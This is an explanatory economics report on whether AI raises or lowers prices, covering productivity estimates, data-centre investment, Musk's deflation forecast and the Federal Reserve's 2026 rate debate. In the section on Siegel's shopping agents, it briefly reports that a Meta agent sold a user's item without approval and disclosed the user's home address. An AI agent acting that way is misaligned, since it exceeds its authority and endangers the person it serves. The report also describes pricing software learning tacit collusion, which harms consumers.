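The calculation holds money wages fixed but lets total spending change. Costs in the example fall by 6 percent, so the economy can produce 6.4 percent more if the workers AI replaces find other jobs. Prices fall by only 4.2 percent, so total spending has to rise by 1.9 percent to buy all the output. Firms keep that increase as profit because they pass on only 70 percent of the saving. If total spending stayed the same, the price level would fall by the full 6 percent whatever share of the saving firms passed on, and with a 70 percent share, money wages would fall by 1.9 percent.

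### Estimates of the productivity gain

Economists who estimate AI's effect on productivity start by multiplying the share of costs affected by the saving on those costs. The method comes from Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one activity raises total factor productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy.

The best-known low estimate came from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024. He estimated that AI would take on tasks worth about 4.6 percent of the economy within ten years and cut their cost by about 14.4 percent:

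0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

By this calculation, AI would add at most 0.66 percent to American total factor productivity over the decade. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to less than 0.53 percent, because early trials had tested easy tasks and AI would save less on hard ones. Even if firms passed on the entire saving, this would lower prices by about 0.07 percent a year. The estimate was based on the abilities and costs of early models, but the share of tasks worth giving to AI grows as models get better and cheaper.

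Yang and An contrast Acemoglu's forecast with those from investment banks, which are far higher, at 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year. The banks' forecasts usually refer to labour productivity, which also rises when firms buy more equipment, so they are not strictly comparable with Acemoglu's. Hulten's theorem can show roughly what share of all costs AI would need to affect to meet them. An extra 1.5 percent of growth a year would leave productivity 16 percent higher after ten years, and costs about 14 percent lower. If AI saves 30 percent on each task it takes on, it would need to affect tasks worth 46 percent of all costs. An extra 3.4 percent a year would require tasks worth 95 percent, or about 47 percent if AI saved 60 percent on each task.

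### Measured productivity up to late 2026

Productivity, measured as output per hour, has grown by 2.3 percent a year in American businesses outside farming since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. That is faster than the 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

In the latest quarter, the third of 2026, productivity grew much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. Output rose by 4.9 percent and hours worked did not change. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests this might explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while the economy grew strongly.

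But quarterly productivity figures swing a lot, partly because output does. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.4 percent.

Statisticians also revise the numbers. In November, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gave the first estimate from BLS, which had raised it by 1.3 points five weeks later. In March 2026 BLS had raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, mostly because people had worked fewer hours than it thought. Revisions of this kind, which Greenspan also faced in 1996, are larger than any effect Acemoglu expected from AI.

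The table compares the estimates. Its last row is the difference between productivity growth since 2019 and growth in the twelve years before.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year | After ten years | What it assumes or measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, upper limit | 0.07 points | 0.66% | 14.4% saving on 4.6% of the economy |
| Acemoglu, allowing for hard tasks | 0.05 points | 0.53% | Smaller savings on difficult work |
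| Worked example | 0.6 points | 6.4% | 30% saving on 20% of costs |
| Investment banks, low | 1.5 points | 16% | Equivalent to a 30% saving on 46% of costs |
| Investment banks, high | 3.4 points | 40% | Equivalent to a 30% saving on 95% of costs |
| Measured increase in growth since 2019 | 0.8 points | 8% | All causes, including AI |

If AI were responsible for the whole measured increase, it would already be adding more in one year than Acemoglu's upper limit for ten years. But the period starts three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, when many low-paid workers in restaurants and shops lost their jobs and average output per hour jumped. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and calculates average productivity growth of 2.7 percent a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. That timing fits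 AI better, though few firms were using it seriously in 2023.

Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the gains came from the rest of the economy. Language models would help most in office work and services, but other changes could also have raised productivity there.

Total factor productivity, the measure Acemoglu used, looks worse. It fell at an annual rate of 2.76 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to a quarterly San Francisco Fed series that Yang and An cite. One quarter of this series is even less reliable than one quarter of output per hour. Still, if firms are buying a lot of equipment, output per hour can rise even when they are not using labour and capital together any better.

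Yang and An's explanation is the productivity J-curve. Firms adopting a new general technology first have to train staff, clean up their data and reorganise their work. They pay for this immediately, and statisticians record most of the spending as ordinary expense, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. The full gains from earlier technologies of this kind took 20 to 40 years to appear. AI may spread faster because firms can use it through computers and networks they already have.

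### How much of the saving reaches buyers

Recent figures on pay and prices give some idea of who is getting the gains from productivity. Unit labour cost is the pay that goes into each unit of output. In the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.8 percent and productivity rose by 4.9 percent, so unit labour costs fell by 2.0 percent:

1.028 / 1.049 = 0.980

Over the whole year, unit labour costs rose by 1.8 percent, while consumer prices rose by about 3.5 percent. Workers received 52.7 percent of the value of output, the smallest share since the series began in 1947. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) reports that pay has not kept pace with output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that company profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter,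 after rising by $384 billion in the second.

These figures are what we would expect if firms kept much of their savings, but they do not measure how much of the savings from AI firms passed on in lower prices. Energy and imported goods also got more expensive, which raises prices without raising unit labour costs. A falling labour share can also come from faster growth in industries that need few workers.

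Acemoglu's distinction between average and marginal productivity helps explain why pay might lag behind productivity. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 5,000 units. It replaces 20 of them with software and still makes 5,000, so output per worker rises from 50 to 62.5. But an extra worker may add no more output than before, and firms base pay on that extra output. Acemoglu expects wages to rise with productivity only if AI also creates new tasks for people.

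### Pricing algorithms

Many firms now set prices with software, which can change a price at almost no cost and react to a rival's price within a second. Yang and An report warnings from the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements that this kind of pricing makes increases in energy prices, tariffs and exchange rates reach consumers faster. It should speed up price cuts as well. A firm that has to print new catalogues may ignore a cost saving of half a percent, while a firm with pricing software can pass it on the same day.

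A shop whose costs fall may have no reason to cut its prices if its rivals match cuts at once. Suppose two online shops each pay £24 for a kettle and sell 100 a day at £30, for a daily profit of £600 each. If one shop cuts its price to £28 and the other takes a day to respond, the first sells 200 kettles that day and makes £800. But if the other shop's software matches the cut at once, each still sells 100 and makes £400, so neither has a reason to cut. Now suppose the factory lowers its price to £20 a kettle. Each shop makes £1,000 a day at £30 and would make £800 at £28, so the price stays at £30 and pass-through is zero, meaning none of the saving reaches customers.

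Economists call this tacit collusion, because the shops keep prices high without agreeing to. Yang and An warn that software can learn this strategy by trial and error, without anyone programming it to, and that one dominant firm with fast software may be enough to keep rivals from cutting prices. Regulators would find this kind of collusion hard to stop, because competition law mostly relies on evidence that firms communicated. Much of the research evidence comes from simulated markets with a few sellers, and such pricing would be harder to keep up in a market with many sellers and easy entry.

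The cost of running AI can also pass through to prices. Yang and An cite a model in which the cost of computing for AI added between 0.18 and 0.41 percentage points to American core inflation between January 2022 and April 2026. The estimate includes what firms paid to run AI but not what AI saved them. The model is also calibrated, meaning that some of its numbers were chosen to fit past data. Computing costs could add to inflation even as token prices fell rapidly, because firms used so much more AI.

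### Siegel's shopping agents

Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus professor of finance at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, expects AI to increase competition by making it easier for customers to switch companies. Pringle (2026) describes his September 2026 argument in *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*. Banks, insurers and phone companies profit from customers who stay with a bad deal because switching is too much trouble. An AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks on its own, could compare offers, negotiate and switch for them. Siegel calls the market positions that agents would threaten "inertial monopolies".

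Suppose a tenth of household spending goes on such services, and inertia lets companies charge 25 percent more than their costs. If agents force that markup down to 15 percent, these services become 8 percent cheaper and the price index falls by 0.8 percent, assuming wages and other prices don't change. That would be twice the yearly effect in the earlier example, but it would happen only once, because markups can't keep shrinking.

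With total spending fixed, the price level would fall only if the economy also produced more, as in the example of the translators. Workers would still gain at the expense of the companies' owners, because their pay would rise relative to prices.

Siegel made a similar forecast about the internet more than 25 years ago and admits the results were mixed. He blames this on customers, who could compare prices easily but still had to act on what they found. Agents can do that for them, but people have to trust the agents first. Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026, and within weeks The Guardian reported that it had sold a Toronto user's item without approval and given the buyer the user's home address. Sellers will have agents too, and a phone company could use one to work out the highest price a customer's agent will accept.

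### Musk's prediction of deflation

On a podcast reported by Fortune (2025), Elon Musk predicted that AI would make the output of goods and services grow faster than the money supply by about the end of 2028. He thought deflation might follow and that interest rates would fall towards zero, but he accepted that AI had not yet raised productivity enough for this to happen. Most analysts quoted in the article expected AI to slow inflation rather than make prices fall.

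In mid-April 2026 Musk wrote on X that the best response to unemployment caused by AI was a "universal high income" paid through cheques from the federal government (Colliander, 2026, *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*). He said the Treasury should send people money because "we will desperately be fighting deflation", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*. In June he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that money would eventually stop being relevant (Fortune, 2026), and in July he told The Economist that this would happen by 2036.

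Musk's reasoning is a version of the quantity equation without velocity. Fox Business' *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve massive* quotes his forecast that "goods and services growth will exceed money supply growth in about three years". He also treated the federal deficit of about $2 trillion a year as the growth of the money supply. But selling a government bond to a household leaves the money supply unchanged, because the money moves from the household to whoever receives the government's spending. The money supply grows when banks or the central bank buy the bond with newly created money. M2, a broad measure of money, grew by about $1.3 trillion in the year to September 2026, from $22.1 trillion to $23.4 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*.

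Velocity can decide whether the forecast comes true. Suppose money grows by 5 percent a year and velocity falls by 1 percent:

price growth = 5 − 1 − output growth

Prices then fall once output grows by more than 4 percent a year, even if it grows more slowly than money. If velocity rose by 1 percent instead, output would have to grow by more than 6 percent.

In the third quarter of 2026, M2 was growing at an annual rate of 6.6 percent, measured from the average of one quarter to the average of the next. Total spending grew by 6.2 percent, so velocity fell by about 0.4 percent. Output grew by 4.3 percent and the average price of that output rose by about 1.8 percent:

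1.062 / 1.043 = 1.018

For each case, the table shows how fast output would have to grow for prices to fall. The last case assumes that velocity rises as it did between early 2025 and early 2026.

| | Money growth | Velocity growth | Prices fall if output grows faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 5% | −1% | 4% |
| United States, third quarter of 2026 | 6.6% | −0.4% | 6.2% |
| M2 growth of the past year, steady velocity | 5.7% | 0 | 5.7% |
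| M2 growth of the past year, rising velocity | 5.7% | +1.5% | 7.2% |

Output growth of 4.3 percent would have been enough to lower prices in the simple example, but not in any of the American cases. The St. Louis Fed's *Does Growth in the Money Supply Predict U.S. Inflation?* (2026) finds that money growth is normally a poor predictor of inflation and becomes useful only when far outside its usual range. Total spending is a better test because it already includes changes in velocity.

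If spending keeps growing by 6.2 percent a year, output must grow faster than that for prices to fall as Musk predicts. Hours worked have grown by about 0.4 percent a year since 2019, so output per hour would have to grow by more than about 5.8 percent a year. It grew by 2.4 percent in the past year, and even the exceptional third quarter fell short of 5.8. The 3.4-point gap happens to equal the highest bank forecast. To meet Musk's date, AI would have to add that much to annual productivity growth by the end of 2028 and keep doing so.

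Spending growth would probably change as well. If output grew by 6 percent a year, a central bank with a 2 percent inflation target would try to make spending grow by about 8 percent, and prices would keep rising. Prices would fall only if the central bank accepted deflation or ran out of ways to raise spending, for example because interest rates had already reached zero. People already disagree about how the Federal Reserve should respond to AI when data centres are also raising demand.

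The cheques Musk proposes are one way to raise spending when interest rates can't fall any further. Economists call this helicopter money, after an image in Friedman's 1969 essay on the optimum quantity of money. If output grew by 10 percent in a year and spending by 6.2 percent, prices would fall by about 3.5 percent. To keep prices steady, the government would have to raise spending growth by about 3.8 percentage points, or roughly $1.2 trillion, and send out more than that if people saved part of the money. If the Treasury sent large enough cheques, the deflation Musk predicts would not happen.

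The claim that money will become irrelevant does not follow from the same reasoning. If output grows much faster than spending, each dollar buys more, so people have more reason to want dollars. In June, according to Fortune, Musk argued in part that the money supply would stop growing once robots did the work. But banks create money when they lend, whether people or robots do the work. Money would lose its purpose only if almost everything, including land, energy and the materials for the robots, became so plentiful that sellers no longer charged for it.

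## 2025 and 2026: does AI lower prices now or raise them first?

In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate for the first time in three years because prices were rising too fast. Many of its officials partly blamed AI. Firms have to spend money building data centres before AI can make much else cheaper. Economists disagree about how long this building stage will last, how much it raises prices, and what a central bank should do in the meantime.

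### Spending arrives before supply

In the economy of 100 workers, each earns 50 a year, and together they make 5,000 units at a price of 1. Suppose ten workers spend a year building data centres that will raise output by a tenth once running, and firms pay for the work with 500 borrowed from banks. Banks lend by creating new deposits, so if everyone else spends 5,000 as before, total spending rises to 5,500. The 100 workers still produce only 5,000 units, 500 of which are now data centres, so prices rise by 10 percent.

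| | Total spending | Output | Price level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| During construction, others spend as before | 5,500 | 5,000 | 1.10 |
| During construction, others spend 500 less | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| Data centres running, spending back at 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 0.91 |
| Data centres running, spending stays at 5,500 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 1.00 |

Building data centres raises the price level only if total spending grows. Prices don't rise if somebody else spends 500 less, for example because families put off buying houses. With a fixed money supply, banks could not create the 500, so the firms would have to borrow it from savers. Prices would still rise if those savers would otherwise have left the money idle, because velocity would increase.

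Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest investors in AI data centres, was $200 billion in 2024. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) cites a projection of nearly $1 trillion by 2027. The increase averages about $270 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of annual American output of roughly $32 trillion. It would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to the growth of total spending if nobody else cut back and the companies bought everything in the United States, but they import many of their chips and build some data centres abroad.

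Rising share prices also add to demand. If shares gain $5 trillion in value and their owners spend 3 cents of each extra dollar, spending rises by $150 billion, or about 0.5 percent. This can happen long before the companies earn the profits that investors expect.

The third source of demand is the expectation of higher income. A household that expects its pay to grow quickly may borrow to buy a car now, and a firm that expects more customers may build a bigger warehouse. In a speech in Iceland on 28 May, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem (2026) compared AI to what economists call a news shock. In a news shock, people learn that the economy will produce more later and start spending more today.

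### Memory chips, electricity and construction

Data centres and phones both need memory chips, and new chip factories take years to build. Musalem says the AI boom has raised demand for memory chips and electricity, among other things. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, said in a speech that prices for chips, other high-tech equipment and software had risen significantly, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Says AI Investment Pushes Up Prices*.

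Suppose dearer chips raise phone prices by 25 percent and people buy 12 percent fewer phones. They then spend 10 percent more on phones and get fewer of them:

0.88 × 1.25 = 1.10

If total spending is fixed, spending more on one product leaves less for other goods, and their prices tend to fall, as in Hawtrey's example of the scarce product.

The average price of a phone can overstate the effect of a shortage. If a shop sells one phone for $150 and another for $850, the average price is $500. If more expensive chips make the cheaper phone unprofitable and the shop stops selling it, the average rises to $850 even though neither phone's price has changed. Some buyers are worse off, but a price index that compares similar phones would show a smaller increase.

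Such goods also have little weight in the cost of living. The 8.5 percent rise in computer prices between June and September 2026 added only about 0.02 percentage points to the consumer price index.

Electricity and construction matter more because almost every firm uses them. In the same speech, Cook said that electricity and water prices had each risen about 5 percent over the previous year, and that wages had picked up in specialist building trades. She also said that companies had spent only a small part of the more than $1.5 trillion in data-centre plans they had announced, so most of the demand was still to come.

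AI data centres compete with homebuilders for electricians, so homebuilders have to pay more for them. AI has also made electricity more expensive, though it isn't the only cause, because power stations' fuel also became more expensive in 2026.

### Oil, tariffs and AI

The Iran war, which began in February 2026, caused a historic oil supply shock. ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) reports that petrol prices helped push consumer price inflation to 3.7 percent in September. New tariffs also raised firms' costs. Inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, the Fed's preferred measure, reached 3.8 percent in October, the highest in three years. AFP's *Inflation bites* names energy, tariffs and the AI boom as causes but does not estimate how much each contributed.

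Oil shortages, tariffs and data-centre construction affect the quantity equation differently. An oil shortage reduces the supply of goods, so prices rise even if total spending stays the same. A tariff raises the price of imports and of products that use them. Building data centres raises total spending unless something offsets it.

In the third quarter of 2026 total spending grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent. Output grew unusually fast, at 4.3 percent. If it had grown by 2 percent instead, prices would have risen by about 4 percent:

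1.062 / 1.02 = 1.041

An oil shortage alone doesn't make total spending grow that fast. AI investment and low interest rates are possible reasons for the growth. Before September the Fed's rate was between 3.50 and 3.75 percent, about the same as inflation, so the real interest rate was close to zero.

Price rises were also widespread. Warsh (2026), the Fed's new chairman, divided the PCE index into its 199 components in his 28 August speech, *In Our Time*. Over the previous year, 54 percent of them had risen by more than 3 percent. That share averaged 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic and peaked at about 77 percent after it. If only oil and chips had become scarce, most of the other components would probably have risen more slowly.

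AI can't have started this inflation, which began in the spring of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kevin Warsh counted 65 months in which inflation had stayed too high and held the central bank responsible. According to the minutes of the Fed's October meeting, described in *Fed minutes* (Rugaber, 2026), a "vast majority" of its 19 policymakers worried that inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and AI construction faded.

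### How much has AI raised inflation?

The Minneapolis Fed's August article concludes that AI is moderately heating up the economy. Minneapolis Fed economist Alisdair McKay calculates that the five companies' planned spending would be about a fifth of the roughly $5.5 trillion in annual private investment. Yet private investment has stayed at about the same share of output since 2018, because the shares going to housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have fallen. So far, the American economy looks more like the example in which others spend less.

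Warsh described a stronger boom. He said business investment in equipment and intangible assets, such as software, had grown by about 9 percent in a year, and AI probably accounted for more than half of the year's growth in capital spending. His description is compatible with the Minneapolis one because the Minneapolis figures include housing.

Part of the offset came from monetary policy. If mortgage rates rise from 6.75 to 7 percent, the monthly payment on a new 30-year loan of $400,000 goes up by about $67, and some families decide not to buy. A company that expects a data centre to return 20 percent a year will hardly change its plans for a quarter-point increase. The consulting firm EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* warns that higher rates could squeeze businesses that depend on borrowing while doing little to slow AI investment. The Minneapolis Fed expects that total investment would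 jump and demand would strengthen if rates fell and housing recovered.

Lundstrom-Imanov (2026), in *The Economics of AI Inference*, offers a precise estimate, but it does not stand up. This May 2026 paper is the source of the 0.18 to 0.41 percentage points that Yang and An cite. Inference is the computing a model does each time somebody uses it. The paper adds its cost to the Phillips curve, an equation that relates inflation to expected inflation and to the output gap, which measures how far output is above or below what the economy can sustain:

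inflation = 0.996 × expected inflation + a × output gap + b × inference cost + other shocks

The number b shows how much inflation rises with inference costs. In the paper's theory, b equals a multiplied by the average AI intensity of firms, which measures how heavily their costs depend on inference. The paper sets this intensity at 0.18 and assumes that 75 percent of firms leave their prices unchanged in any period. Its own formula then gives:

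a = 0.25 × (1 − 0.996 × 0.75) / 0.75 = 0.084

b = 0.18 × 0.084 = 0.015

But the paper's estimate of b is 0.087, nearly six times as high. To get 0.087 from the formula, the average AI intensity would have to be 1.03, but the model's maximum is 1. Another regression in the paper, which relates b to AI intensity, implies a value of about 0.0007. These three numbers should roughly agree, but the largest is more than 100 times the smallest.

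Even 0.18 is far too high if it means a share of costs. Warsh mentioned reports that the two leading AI companies were selling tokens at a rate of more than $100 billion a year. Even if every customer were American, that would be about 0.3 percent of American output. Other suppliers would add to it, but not enough to reach 18 percent.

The paper also defines its main result in two ways. In the abstract, inference costs account for 0.18 to 0.41 points of headline inflation over the whole period. In the results, the same figures are the effect on core inflation of a typical (one-standard-deviation) change in inference costs. The data include electricity prices, which rose in 2022 and 2026 for reasons that have little to do with AI. Computing costs do feed into prices, but this calibration can't show by how much.

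### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split* reports that at the Fed's January 2026 meeting, some officials expected a productivity boom to lower inflation, while others worried that AI investment was creating financial risks.

Warsh was the best-known optimist. Before he became Fed chairman in May, he wrote in The Wall Street Journal that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force" and argued that this would let the Fed cut interest rates. Jai Kedia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the argument "a forecast dressed as a framework" in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (8 May 2026).

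Kedia objects that nobody knows how much AI will raise productivity. Estimates range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to Goldman Sachs's 1.5, and AI companies expect more. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, drawing on earlier technologies, put the figure between 0.8 and 1.3. A central bank that cuts rates based on one estimate could repeat its mistake of 2021, when it treated inflation as temporary.

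Kedia does see a good argument for letting AI lower prices. If the productivity gain is permanent, the Fed could reconsider its 2 percent target and let cheaper production lower prices, much as Selgin proposes. But that would be a long-term reform and gives no reason to cut rates soon. Cutting rates when costs fall would work against the reform, because it raises total spending and keeps prices from falling.

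As chairman, Warsh became more cautious. In August he asked whether and when AI would cause a lasting rise in productivity, but did not give an answer. On 16 October, at a meeting in Bangkok, he said that AI was "obviously hitting the demand side of the economy" before the supply side, and called it a shock that central bankers had to recognise. He still expected more productivity and wealth eventually, but thought the path would be "very bumpy".

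On 16 November he told a conference in San Francisco that AI might speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, notes that he did not mention inflation, though many of his colleagues blamed data centres for faster price rises. Levin (2026), in the newspaper column *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls his original view a long-run bet.

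Cook gave the most detailed forecast in a speech on 28 September, which Irwin (2026) quotes in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*. She expected productivity gains to provide "modest disinflation within the next few years", but not in time to offset the broadening price pressure later in 2026. She thought AI was adding to inflation in the short term and delaying its return to 2 percent.

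She separated price rises within the AI industry from those that spread beyond it. If chips and software become more expensive because buyers want more of them, the increase should ease once suppliers catch up. Raising interest rates to stop it would be a mistake, because they affect the whole economy, not just one industry. She worried more about rising prices for construction, labour and energy, which other industries also need.

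The distinction is hard to apply. A shortage of memory chips starts as a relative price change, but it raises the cost of phones, cars and washing machines. Whether other prices then fall to offset this depends on total spending, as in the phone example. Cook favoured holding rates steady in the speech about the $1.5 trillion of plans, but prices kept rising and by October she was voting for an increase.

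Musalem calls himself an optimist about AI but wants proof before the Fed relies on it. His staff estimated a 25 percent probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026. Their statistical model sorts the past into periods of fast and slow growth and compares recent data with each. Measured productivity growth had just slowed to 0.8 percent.

That part of his case has weakened since May because productivity growth jumped in the third quarter. In its September statement, the Fed described productivity as "strong". But growth over the full year was close to its long-run average, so the data still don't prove that a new period of fast growth has begun.

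Musalem's argument about policy depends less on the latest figures. If the Fed keeps rates high and the productivity gains arrive, it can cut rates then. If it cuts early and the gains don't arrive, inflation stays high and people may stop believing that it will return to 2 percent. Lenders would then demand higher interest rates, which would discourage the investment that low rates were supposed to encourage. Musalem says less about the drawback of waiting, which is that firms and workers may face unnecessarily weak demand for a time.

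Other Fed officials also moved towards higher rates. Almazora (2026), in *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote*, reported on 19 October that officials increasingly saw the investment boom as a lasting source of inflation. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, were among those weighing its effect on prices. Hammack and Cook dissented at the October meeting, voting for an increase. Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, describes how rarely a governor and a regional president have dissented together.

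| Meeting in 2026 | Decision | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 January | No change | 3.50–3.75% |
| 28–29 July | No change | 3.50–3.75% |
| 15–16 September | Unanimous increase | 3.75–4.00% |
| 27–28 October | No change, two votes for an increase | 3.75–4.00% |
| 8–9 December | Investors expected an increase | 4.00–4.25% if the Fed raised it by a quarter point |

Nearly all policymakers expected a quarter-point increase in December, according to the October minutes, and two suggested that half a point might be necessary. Christopher Waller, another governor, also raised the possibility of half a point in November.

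Supporters of lower rates often point to Greenspan's decision in 1996 not to raise them. Musalem replies that the real rate was above 3 percent then, and that cheap imports, smaller government deficits and a recession in Asia were also holding prices down. In late 2026 the real rate was close to zero.

In the 1990s, costs fell years before most forecasters expected faster growth, but with AI, investors and companies started spending on the expected gains before those gains appeared in the statistics. AI is therefore more likely to raise prices at first.

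### Why lower inflation may not bring lower interest rates

Even if AI reduces inflation, interest rates may not fall. Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, made this argument in *Kevin Warsh Is in for a Rude Awakening* (Roubini, 2026) in March, two months before Warsh took office. He argues that AI would lower inflation by making productivity and output grow faster, and that faster growth raises the neutral real interest rate. Firms want to borrow more because investment is more profitable, and households want to borrow against higher future incomes. Without a higher real rate, they would try to spend more than the economy can produce.

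If the neutral real rate is 1 percent and inflation is 3 percent, the neutral money rate is 4 percent. If AI lowers inflation to 2 percent and raises the neutral real rate to 2 percent, the neutral money rate is still 4 percent. In Selgin's machine example with steady total spending, lower inflation and a higher real rate also cancel out, so bonds keep paying 5 percent while prices fall.

Musalem adds that the effect depends on whether people expect the gain to last. If they expect productivity to jump and then slowly return to its old path, they save some of the extra income for the leaner years ahead. Costs then fall by more than demand rises, and both inflation and the neutral rate tend to fall. If they expect productivity to keep growing quickly for many years, they spend more now, and demand may grow by more than supply. Someone who expects a long AI boom therefore has less reason to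 call for lower interest rates than someone who expects a short one.

This weakens Kedia's remedy as well. Kedia wants the Fed to follow a published formula, so that rates would come down automatically if AI lowered inflation, and nobody would have to predict what AI companies will do next. A common formula, the Taylor rule, is:

interest rate = neutral real rate + inflation + half of (inflation − 2) + half of the output gap

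The table assumes an output gap of zero.

| | Neutral real rate | Inflation | Rate under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 inflation | 1% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| October 2026 inflation, AI boom raises the neutral rate | 2% | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| AI lowers inflation, neutral rate stays the same | 1% | 2% | 3.0% |
| AI lowers inflation and raises the neutral rate | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |

The formula responds to inflation without a forecast, but someone still has to estimate the neutral rate, which depends on how much growth people expect from AI. A one-point error in that estimate changes the interest rate the formula gives by one point. Warsh said in August that economists did not understand the economy well enough to rely on such a rule.

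There are also reasons to doubt that the neutral rate will rise much. Cristina Arellano of the Minneapolis Fed explains that in standard models the rate depends mainly on consumption growth. Technology makes up about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption, so its growth may have only a small effect on the rate. Musalem mentions research in which AI replaces workers and income shifts towards the rich, who save more of it, which would push the neutral rate down.

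### Panetta on who receives the gains

*Bank of Italy says the way AI gains are shared could affect* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises a speech on 21 September in which Fabio Panetta, governor of the Bank of Italy, focused on the distribution of income. Panetta agreed that investment in computing, energy and specialist labour was already raising demand in the countries that lead in AI. What happens next depends on whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly gives them new tasks.

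If AI creates new tasks, employers compete for workers and pay rises. Workers who expect to earn more start spending more, perhaps before productivity has improved, so the upward pressure on prices lasts longer. If AI replaces workers, income moves to the owners of capital. People who fear for their jobs spend less and save more, and inflation falls sooner.

Lower inflation could be a sign that workers are doing badly. Panetta did not predict which path would dominate. He expected the effects to differ between firms and industries, with large companies probably adopting AI faster. He also advised central banks to give more weight to observed activity, demand and inflation than to uncertain estimates of the neutral rate.

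### When job losses cut spending

Suppose AI raises output per worker from 50 to 62.5 units in the economy of 100 workers. Firms can now make 5,000 units with 80 workers, so they lay off 20. The money wage stays at 50 per worker, so total wages fall from 5,000 to 4,000, and the firms' owners receive the other 1,000 as profit.

| | Total spending | Workers employed | Output | Price level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
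| Before AI | 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| Laid-off workers find new jobs, spending holds | 5,000 | 100 | 6,250 | 0.80 |
| They stay unemployed, owners spend their profits | 5,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| They stay unemployed, owners save half, firms keep prices | 4,500 | 72 | 4,500 | 1.00 |
| They stay unemployed, owners save half, firms cut prices | 4,500 | 80 | 5,000 | 0.90 |

If the owners save 500 and nobody borrows it to spend or invest, total spending falls to 4,500. Firms that keep their prices at 1 can then sell only 4,500 units. Making those takes 72 workers, so the firms lay off eight more. Those workers also spend less, which can deepen the slump. If firms cut prices to 0.90, they can still sell 5,000 units and cover their costs, because each unit now costs only 0.80 in wages.

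In the last case, a price index would fall 10 percent because people spent less. Output has not grown, and a fifth of the workers have no income but still owe the same amount on their mortgages. This is demand-driven deflation, even though a better technology started it.

A central bank would normally cut interest rates so that firms and households borrow the 500. But it can't always tell this case from one in which spending holds up and the laid-off workers lack the skills for the jobs on offer. Curran (2026), in *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*, reports a speech in which Cook warned that higher unemployment in a productivity boom may not mean the economy has spare capacity. If employers can't use the people looking for work, lower rates would mostly raise prices. Training and other government policies would help those people more.

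If weak spending is the problem, total spending should slow and inflation should fall as unemployment rises. By late 2026, however, total spending was growing quickly and inflation was rising. AFP reports that unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November. The number of jobs also dropped unexpectedly that month, but the labour force was shrinking because of ageing and lower immigration. In September Cook saw little evidence that AI was widely disrupting the labour market.

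Spending could also fall without job losses from AI. In his November speech, Warsh described a case in which AI investments earn less than investors expect, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. There were already small signs of doubt in the summer. The Federal Reserve's (2026) minutes of its July meeting show that shares in AI infrastructure companies had stopped rising since the previous meeting. Lenders were also asking for a larger premium on the debt of hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres.

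If the five largest AI investors reached $1 trillion a year and then returned to their 2024 level, they would spend $800 billion a year less, equal to about 2.5 percent of American output. Some of that loss would fall on foreign suppliers, but shareholders would probably cut their spending too. The finished data centres would still be running, so the economy could produce more while people spent less, and both would push prices down.
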